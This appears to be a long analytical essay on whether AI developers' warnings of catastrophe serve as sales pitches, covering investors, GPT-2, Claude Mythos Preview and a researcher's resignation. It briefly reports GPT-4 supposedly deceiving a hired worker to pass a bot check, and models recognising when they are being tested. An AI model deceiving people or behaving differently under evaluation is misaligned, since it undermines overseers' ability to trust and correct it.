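Jacobin's editors summarize this argument above Seymour's essay, writing that AI insiders who warn of extinction mean that "their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". Seymour spends much of the essay on the argument's first step, which includes his objection to speaking of an AI's "goals". He thinks researchers use such words as shorthand, and that criti-hype "exploits that slip" from shorthand to real causes. In his view, a large language model is only a fixed function, with nothing inside it that lasts from one use to the next.

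If Seymour is right, people who give the warning credit the product with a power it lacks, as a dishonest salesman would, although he grants that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But his point about goals supports the sales argument less than he suggests. If we treat an agent as though it wants to finish a job, and so correctly predict that it will, the customer gets what he paid for, whether or not the agent really wants anything.

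In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune in October, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, allows that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". He considers the warning from Coxon and Amodei part of the sale, "intentional or not". "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails", he writes. He also observes that the alarm of March 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. But ChatGPT's release four months earlier also came before that investment, and a product that people could try for themselves probably impressed investors more than that month's open letter did.

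Some frightening stories about AI have also been misleading. Quanta Magazine (2026) examined a famous one, in which GPT-4 supposedly tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. OpenAI told the story in GPT-4's system card, a document that companies publish voluntarily to describe a model's training, failures and safety tests. It left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment, which made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. The magazine suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy", but it says only "perhaps" on whether the story brought OpenAI any customers.

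Another of Serazio's findings fits poorly with his thesis. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs. Other commercials he mentions offer help with organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. The companies seem to prefer reassurance in the advertising they pay for. Serazio could answer that the warnings establish that AI is powerful, while the commercials make it feel familiar, which an unpopular technology needs. If so, the commercials are what sell AI to the public, and the warnings must help sell it to someone else, presumably investors and large businesses.

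Not every danger makes a product attractive, even to businesses. The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He thinks a company that believes its own warning should stop building, and that one that doesn't is frightening millions of people to enrich its shareholders. This leaves out a company that believes the warning but also believes a worse builder would take its place. The comparison is still useful for thinking about sales. A truck fire would be no use to anyone, so warning of it would not help sell trucks, just as tobacco companies did not advertise that smoking causes cancer.

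The abilities that make an AI model dangerous are sometimes ones that customers want. A model that is good at breaking into software is usually good at writing and repairing it, so a warning about its hacking also advertises its coding. A warning that the model may deceive its operators is much less useful for selling it, because a customer such as a bank has no use for software that conceals things from it. The argument that warnings help sell AI is therefore more plausible for warnings about misuse than for warnings about machines escaping control, although Seymour and Serazio are mostly writing about the second kind.

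The possibility that AI kills everyone gives investors no reason to prefer shares in other companies, because they would lose those investments too. They can ignore extinction and consider only the futures in which they survive to collect their returns. But they do have to consider the chance that frightened governments will close the AI company.

Suppose an investor thinks a developer has a 20% chance of building AI that transforms the economy, which would make the company worth $5 trillion, and that it will otherwise be worth $0.5 trillion. The expected value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or $1.4 trillion. If a warning persuades her that the chance is 30%, the expected value rises to $1.85 trillion. But if the same warning also persuades her that there is a 25% chance of a ban that would make the company worthless, the expected value is 0.75 × 1.85, or just under $1.39 trillion, which is slightly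 less than before the warning. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how steps 1 and 2 can both be true while step 3 fails.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, distinguishes the question of whether hype and investment have increased from the question of whether talk of existential risk caused the increase. Nobody disputes that hype and investment have increased.

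### What the companies say when they want money

People who defend the warnings often reply that if warning of disaster helped sell AI, every developer would do it. They point to Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI as companies that don't.

xAI should not be on that list. Its founder, Elon Musk, said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", signed the March 2023 letter, and has been warning about extinction for longer than almost any other executive. Meta fits much better. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical", and the company's chief AI scientist for many years, Yann LeCun, ridiculed the idea. Mistral and DeepSeek have not made warnings of extinction a notable part of their public image either. Some of the companies that have earned most from AI were also relaxed about it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June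 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence showing up. Later that year Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips nearly everyone in the industry was trying to buy, compared AI to a microwave oven.

A company can sell a great deal of AI without frightening anybody, but that doesn't show that fear is useless to the companies that do use it. Similarly, Volvo built its name on safety, and that helps it sell cars even though Ferrari did not. Meta let anyone download its models for years, so it could hardly have called them lethal. Warnings suit Anthropic's business much better, because it keeps its models on its own or its partners' computers, charges for access, and benefits from a reputation for care.

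OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer comparison, since they sell similar products to similar customers. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and promised them that "our positive message will win over time". She evidently thought fear was the weaker pitch. By the same account, though, Anthropic's latest reported revenue was running at $30 billion a year against OpenAI's $25 billion (Dresser disputed the accounting), and in May investors valued Anthropic above OpenAI for the first time. Anthropic was also ahead in coding, so the comparison can't show how much its gloomier message contributed to its success.

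A second prediction is that if companies warn of disaster to raise money, they will warn most often while they are raising it. Defenders say the opposite happened in October 2024, when Anthropic was seeking investment and Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long and hopeful essay about AI curing diseases and ending poverty. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age*, published the month before, was even more optimistic. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical study of both essays, Altman acknowledged risk only in a remark about "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges".

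The same study quotes Amodei's reasons for having said so little about AI's benefits until then. One was that AI companies that talk about benefits can sound like propagandists, or as if they want to distract people from the downsides. A suspicious reader could take this as public relations advice, since a company that warns about AI would sound more candid and customers might trust it more. Amodei may have meant only that he disliked sounding like a propagandist, and the remark fits either reading.

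In 2026 the timing looks like it fits the critics' case much better. Amodei published his essay on the risks in January, and Anthropic announced in April that it had a model too dangerous for general release. On 28 May, seven weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. On 1 June the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. In September, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slower pace. Business Insider reported that same month that Anthropic was aiming for a stock market listing in October, according to Forge Global, a firm that trades shares in private companies. By early October, Bloomberg reported a target of mid-November.

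This timing is suggestive, but a company that spends most of a year raising money will probably make most of its statements while doing so. In September, Amodei was also proposing that companies improve their products more slowly, which seems unlikely to appeal to people about to buy shares in one of them. Coxon was leaving and had no reason to help the listing unless he kept a stake. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would count each company's warnings month by month over several years and compare the months before funding rounds with all the others.

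### A model too dangerous to release, in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a model for safety reasons for the first time. The model, GPT-2, could write coherent paragraphs, which was new. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would release only a much smaller version "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI was concerned about misuse such as fake news and spam, and did not claim that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe.

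Researchers immediately disagreed about the decision, some calling it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review six months later. In May OpenAI switched to what it called a staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time, and by August it had released a model half the size of the full one. Its policy team reported that month that it had found no malicious uses of the versions then available. The team also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modeling, also replicated it in August. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying that larger models had come out in the meantime.

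GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, and withholding it got OpenAI a good deal of press. In July 2019, between the first announcement and the last, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company, which fits the critics' view that warnings of disaster help sell AI. But the warning cannot have won OpenAI customers, because the company had no product to sell until 2020. If it brought in money, it did so by impressing investors. Microsoft's engineers could read the technical paper, and it's hard to believe they learned much from the press coverage that wasn't in the paper.

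The story shows that a company can be wrong about a danger and suffer no penalty for it. It doesn't prove that such warnings are always stunts, though later writers often tell it that way. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and the danger of a new kind of program is hard to judge before anyone has used it. Still, a reader who remembered GPT-2 had good reason to be skeptical of the next warning.

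### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. If such abilities spread to careless or hostile people, Anthropic wrote, the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

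Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems first. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

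Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes Altman comparing Anthropic to someone who has built a bomb and offers to sell a $100 million shelter to whichever potential victims they pick as customers. He called this "incredible marketing" and said fear was probably the best way for a few people to justify keeping control of AI to themselves. He also granted that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate. Anthropic was in fact giving away the $100 million, as credits, though its partners would be paying customers once those ran out. Altman was a competitor, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 seven years earlier, but he could still be right, and he presumably knows more about marketing AI than most of Anthropic's other critics.

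Emily Bender made a broader objection, telling the BBC in May that such announcements were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The word "unsubstantiated" was partly fair on the day of the announcement. Anthropic had described a handful of flaws that programmers had already fixed, but for many of the rest it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known. That is a responsible way to treat an unrepaired flaw, but it meant outsiders had to take much of the claim on trust.

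By the time Bender spoke, outsiders had tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated company had no defenders or alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

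Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) gathered all the public evidence its researchers could find. They treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, though Anthropic's announcement had praised them together. To measure exploitation, they combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI found some basis for the claim by some skeptics that the two models were about equal, because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one the partners received.

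The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase could reflect a more capable model, but the partners had also just received free usage worth a lot of money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as extensively. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools they already had. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren’t just 'hype'", and that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

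So Anthropic was right about one of the two skills and may have exaggerated the other. People with no product to defend reached about the same conclusion. The independent developer Simon Willison called the security risks credible within days of the announcement and thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off. Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours had made an alarmed video about the model. After complaints, he revisited the subject in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* and put himself at "50/50".

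Mythos Preview is therefore a poor example of criti-hype in either sense, because the central claim was largely true. This doesn't refute Serazio's version of the sales argument, since he never said the danger had to be fake. An accurate warning may sell AI better than a false one, because customers can check it.

Anthropic meant to make money from models like Mythos Preview from the start. It wrote in April that its eventual goal was for users to deploy them "at scale", and when it expanded the project it said that it was working as quickly as it could towards general access, for which it still needed better safeguards. It released Mythos 5 in June, shortly before the US government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. By October security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1 through a program with three tiers of access. All of this fits both the view that the April warning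 was a product launch and the view that Anthropic did exactly what it had said it would. In its report on the June filing, Fortune (2026) wrote that the company's advances in coding and cybersecurity had "enticed new business customers", which attributes the new business to what the models could do. Those customers might have come sooner if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April.

Some left-wing critics of the industry reject this line of attack. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, write that calling AI a bubble or a con, or its doomsayers advertisers, "falls woefully short" of explaining what is going on. They cite visas revoked because an AI tool flagged someone's speech, and a jobs crisis. They have no sympathy for AI companies, but they think that people who spend their time proving a technology is weaker than advertised will be badly prepared for what it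 does.

### What investors and buyers do

The stock market offers some evidence about investors, most of it indirect because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when they gave these warnings. On 9 April, two days after the announcement, shares in American software companies fell sharply. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) linked the fall to Anthropic's decision to hold the model back. Investors apparently believed the model was strong enough to hurt other companies' business, as one would expect from steps 1 and 2 of the sales argument.

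But investors had reacted the same way before. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won't 'Reshape Cybersecurity'* describes a panicky reaction to Anthropic's February announcement of a security product called Claude Code Security. *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that on 27 March, after an unsecured data cache revealed that Mythos existed, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5 percent and shares in Okta and Zscaler fell 6 percent. The leak also raised fears about security, so the February announcement is the clearer case. If an ordinary product announcement can set off the same selling as a warning, investors are probably responding to news of what the model can do, and the alarming tone may add little.

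*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a larger study, points the same way. It covers 29 dates on which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released leading models. It compares the companies whose share prices move most closely with AI against those whose prices move least, after subtracting the returns that standard models predict from the preceding months. The AI-exposed shares did better around the releases, by roughly 0.7 to 1.2 percent in one set of estimates. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the dates of famous warnings, such as the one-sentence statement of May 2023 or Coxon's resignation, though it would be the most direct check on step 3 possible with public data.

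*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks, published between 2016 and 2025, by type of risk and tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding shares that are sensitive to each type. They do for at least one type, where the news mostly reflects how clear or uncertain AI policy is, but the result doesn't hold for AI risk in general. The study doesn't measure how a warning affects a developer's value. Its finding is consistent with the suspicion that investors who read about the dangers of AI are thinking partly about the government.

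There is even less evidence about customers. A direct test would show some people a warning about a model and others a plain description, then ask how capable they think it is and what they would pay for it. No published experiment of that kind has come up in the dispute. Political scientists at the University of Zurich showed headlines about catastrophic AI risk to some of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, but they measured how much people worried about different risks, not whether they would buy anything. In an online experiment on AI's environmental effects, optimistic messages made people keener on AI-enabled appliances, while pessimistic ones raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. This doesn't refute the argument that warnings of disaster help sell AI, because pollution is a much smaller fear than extinction and doesn't imply that the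 product is powerful.

In another experiment, researchers gave 1,200 Americans messages about extinction in a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. All three raised support for regulating AI, the hopeful one most. The fearful one had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

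## How far self-interest discredits an insider's warning

Listeners have to decide how far to trust whoever gives a warning, even if nobody can measure what it does for sales. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how hard that can be. Within about a week, critics had accused him both of advertising the industry and of plotting against it.

### The resignation and the replies

Coxon, then 27, worked on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. On the evening of 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that neither was acting responsibly and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

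*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the researcher did not call either company's safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate to the pressure the companies were under. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not be making such a decision alone. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes his suggestion that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

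Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, replied within 90 minutes. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He gave his figure of more than 10 percent in the same post. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. According to paddo, two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

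On 12 September Dario Amodei joined in with his essay on pacing. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In an interview with CBS that weekend he accused his own industry of having lied about the risks "for too long", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

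Anthropic kept building, and Amodei's essay specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Amodei, paddo concludes, agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed the opposite remedy. Coxon wanted to take the decision away from private companies, whereas in the essay Anthropic sets its own pace and invites outside evaluators to watch. Amodei makes the familiar argument that a less careful company would otherwise get there first, the same argument Coxon had just resigned over. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". It may have changed nothing, but it is doubtful that it cost nothing, with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public.

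### Attacks from opposite directions

Some critics of AI hype treated the resignation as more hype. The journalist Kat Tenbarge wrote that apocalyptic proclamations were "a tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation (Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*).

Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, made nearly the opposite charge. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) portrays Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the big AI companies and then chose his moment to go public. He reports that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021, and that in 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip",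 though the scholarship program did exist. He adds that 80,000 Hours spent years advising bright young people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within.

These charges are hard to reconcile. An activist who joined AI companies to slow them down was not trying to sell their products. Tenbarge could reply that the activist helped sell them anyway, but then his motives, scholarship and friends don't matter.

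Goertzel does make one good point, unrelated to money. If Coxon already believed that AI was likely to be lethal, he did not discover this inside the companies, and he might have given the same warning whatever he saw there. But Coxon did give Axios some reasons that came from the job. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that models' awareness of being under test, once science fiction, is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which is an observation other people can check.

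Critics and reporters disagreed on how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. In a post reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach such a firm conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios it was four months. paddo gives the same figure but also repeats a report that he started in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. Fortune wrote in its headline that he had worked at "the lab" for three years, but its article divided those years between two companies.

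How long he worked at Anthropic affects how much he could have learned about it, because six weeks is not long to find out what senior people say in private. It matters less for what he learned about OpenAI, where he had worked for more than two years. By every account except the headline's, he left Anthropic before his shares vested (became his to keep), which he says takes six months.

Coxon's critics also objected to the publicity. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this looks more organized than it was. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he suspects that Coxon asked safety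 groups to spread the word but calls the result "opportunistic media coordination", because nobody involved seems to have expected such a large audience.

On 24 September the news outlet Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, had been booking Jacob Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any outside organization. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

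If that report is right, Coxon misled people, and they should be more careful with any claim that rests on his word alone. But using a publicist is not evidence for or against the danger, since anti-smoking campaigners and tobacco companies both had press officers.

### What an insider is in a position to know

Gary Marcus rejects Coxon's prediction but defends him. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to what he sees as an attempt at character assassination, apparently from the political right, citing lies about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus liked that Coxon's posts "cast light on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking". Coxon can testify to that because he spent three years at the two companies, and Hubinger then corroborated it.

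Marcus sees much less reason to trust these people on how the world works outside their technical field. Even if a machine were superintelligent and hostile, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human. He has never seen anyone do this well, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book he reviewed.

An insider can be an excellent witness that his colleagues are afraid without being a good judge of whether their fear is justified. Self-interest does little to discredit Coxon's testimony about the fear, because several people who still work at the companies backed it up. His testimony also counts against one version of the argument that the warnings are a sales pitch. If they were, executives should sound more frightened in public than among themselves, but Coxon described the reverse. In a post that Zeteo reproduced, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers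 "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he heard the same people express fear. Hubinger confirmed that the belief is sincere, but the comparison between public and private talk still depends mostly on Coxon.

Coxon's charge of irresponsibility is weaker than it sounds, at least against Anthropic. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which colleagues could use to justify pushing ahead. This is a complaint about the decision to race, which people can judge without inside information.

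Lambert suggests that insiders can be wrong about the danger without being corrupt. He believes Coxon is acting in good faith. But he finds that people at OpenAI and especially Anthropic work with a "religious energy", and he thinks living among them would distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks it is worth debating whether AI will cause disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure.

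If Lambert is right, the worries of three people at Anthropic are not three independent pieces of evidence of the danger, because they work together. But he grants that many of these researchers bet on AI very early and have repeatedly been right about what it would be able to do. That record should count for something when they predict what the next models can do, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

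### How much a motive should count

The odds calculation that applies to a belief's origins can also measure how much to discount a warning because of the insider's motive. The numbers here are again invented for illustration.

A listener starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears a warning from someone who benefits from giving it, perhaps an executive whose product sounds more powerful as a result. He would give the warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. The warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so her odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent.

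Now she hears instead from someone who loses by warning, perhaps an employee who gives up a salary and shares. He would give the warning with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and only 0.05 if it were not. The ratio is 6, so her odds rise to 6 to 9 and her belief to 40 percent. His warning is much stronger evidence than the executive's because he would hardly ever invent a danger, even though he would usually keep quiet about a real one. The executive's motive makes his warning weak evidence, but the warning still raises her belief a little.

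The 40 percent figure is right only if the listener had picked out this employee beforehand and then waited to see what he did, but hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of Coxon until he resigned. Suppose there are 100 employees like the second speaker, each deciding independently. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them gives the warning is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is more than 99 percent. The news that somebody has quit in alarm is then almost no evidence of danger, because it would almost certainly have come anyway. The number who quit would be far more informative, since the listener should expect about 5 if the danger is not real and about 30 if it is.

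Most of the large developers' thousands of employees have not resigned. Hubinger's case shows that staying doesn't mean disagreeing, so counting resignations is a crude method too. A survey is better because it reaches people who would never have made the news. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, for the paper *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and worried people may have been keener to answer. The survey also predates nearly everything Coxon was reacting to. Still, the results make it hard to argue that only people with something to sell hold this belief.

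Coxon falls between the two speakers. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The same interview revealed that he still has equity in OpenAI. Someone who thinks that warnings raise the value of AI companies will see a motive there, but Coxon had accused OpenAI by name and raised the possibility of a ban, which would make those shares worth much less. The equity mainly makes his sacrifice smaller, because it is easier to give up one fortune while keeping part of another. He also became famous, and Goertzel notes that Coxon told Time he hopes to work on explaining the next few years of AI to the public. Overall, he is closer to the employee than to the executive, but a listener who had never heard of him before September should not move anywhere near 40 percent because of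 him.

Hubinger said in his reply that AI could kill everyone, which might make Anthropic's work seem important. He also said that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which is an admission against his employer's interest about something he knows first-hand. He didn't become known only by warning about AI, since he already held the job, though people who are worried about extinction are more likely to apply for that job. His admission is probably the most valuable testimony in the episode, but it got less attention than his guess of 10 percent.

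Amodei most resembles the executive in the example. His agreement with Coxon should move people slightly.

### Money and careers in safety research

The same reasoning applies to safety researchers outside the companies, who may look independent and often have close ties to developers.

The people Marcus calls doomers get much of their money from a few very rich donors. He guesses that they have raised close to a billion dollars, if not more. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and later cofounded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Daniela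 Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, and he joined Anthropic himself in 2025.

The ties may soon get much stronger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock market listings, and much of the money would presumably go to causes other than AI. But Coefficient Giving already funds Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant and was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading developers is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the people who check on the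 companies will have more money if the companies' shares do well.

People also move between organizations. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's institute before he joined Anthropic. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Paul Christiano once ran OpenAI's research on aligning language models, then left and founded a nonprofit research center. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, says this looks like a public relations move, noting that OpenAI had promised California's attorney general an additional director who was not on the company's own board and that the appointment came about six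 weeks before the deadline.

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published a study of the AI safety community, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in the journal First Monday. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's recruiting and its production of knowledge reinforce each other, and that members carry their assumptions into companies, universities and policy organizations. Coxon's path, as Goertzel tells it, fits this account quite well. This raises a different worry from bribery, which is that a young researcher may get the reading list, the scholarship, the first job and the friends from the same few hundred people, and may never meet anyone well informed who disagrees.

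The financial ties are real, but it is less clear what they would lead people to say. Safety researchers have an interest in the public believing in the danger, because their funding depends on it. They also have a growing interest in the companies prospering. Someone serving both interests would say that the danger is grave, that the answer is more safety research, and that the companies can meanwhile carry on. Listeners should discount that message heavily. They have less reason to discount a demand to stop the companies, because it threatens the speaker's own financial interests. Tallinn, for instance, invested his own money in Anthropic and less than two years later signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause.

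### Warnings from people with less to gain

Safety researchers reply that many people gave the warning before anyone had an AI product to sell. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would design still better machines. He thought it would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

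In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026), a skeptic, finds the discussion frustrating and the hazard badly defined, but he grants that the concern is old. He objects to the discussion's timing, so close to the AI companies' stock market listings.

Commercial interest cannot explain why Turing and Good had the idea that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but it might explain why the idea gets so much attention in a particular month, so suspicion is sensible there. Turing's and Good's early warnings are also limited as evidence. They show that a person with no stake can reach this fear by reasoning, but Turing had never seen a large language model and could not say whether one is dangerous.

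More recent warnings came from people who had seen the models and risked something by speaking. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After reporters revealed the policy, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he did not know he would when he refused to sign.

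Other insiders gave up less by leaving. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, but he was 75 and had been there for a decade. Mills observes that the researchers who resigned from Google over safety had mostly worked there for years and had presumably received their stock. Leike moved to a competitor. Kokotajlo took a larger risk than any of them, but he now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts where AI is heading, and Coxon hopes to do something similar. Both have more to gain from alarming people now than they did when they quit, so what they say from now on deserves somewhat less weight than what they said as they left.

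## Whether talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction argument, talk of future catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms, such as biased hiring software, fake pornography, surveillance and AI weapons. If that is right, someone who sincerely and even correctly warns of catastrophe can help developers avoid being held to account for what AI is doing now, even if the warning never helps them sell anything.

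"Attention" can mean the public's concern, news coverage, research money or lawmakers' time, and people on both sides of the dispute often fail to specify which they mean. Talk of extinction could displace one of these without displacing the others. For example, a scare might fill the newspapers for a month without changing what people worry about, or redirect a foundation's grants with little news coverage.

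### The argument in autumn 2026

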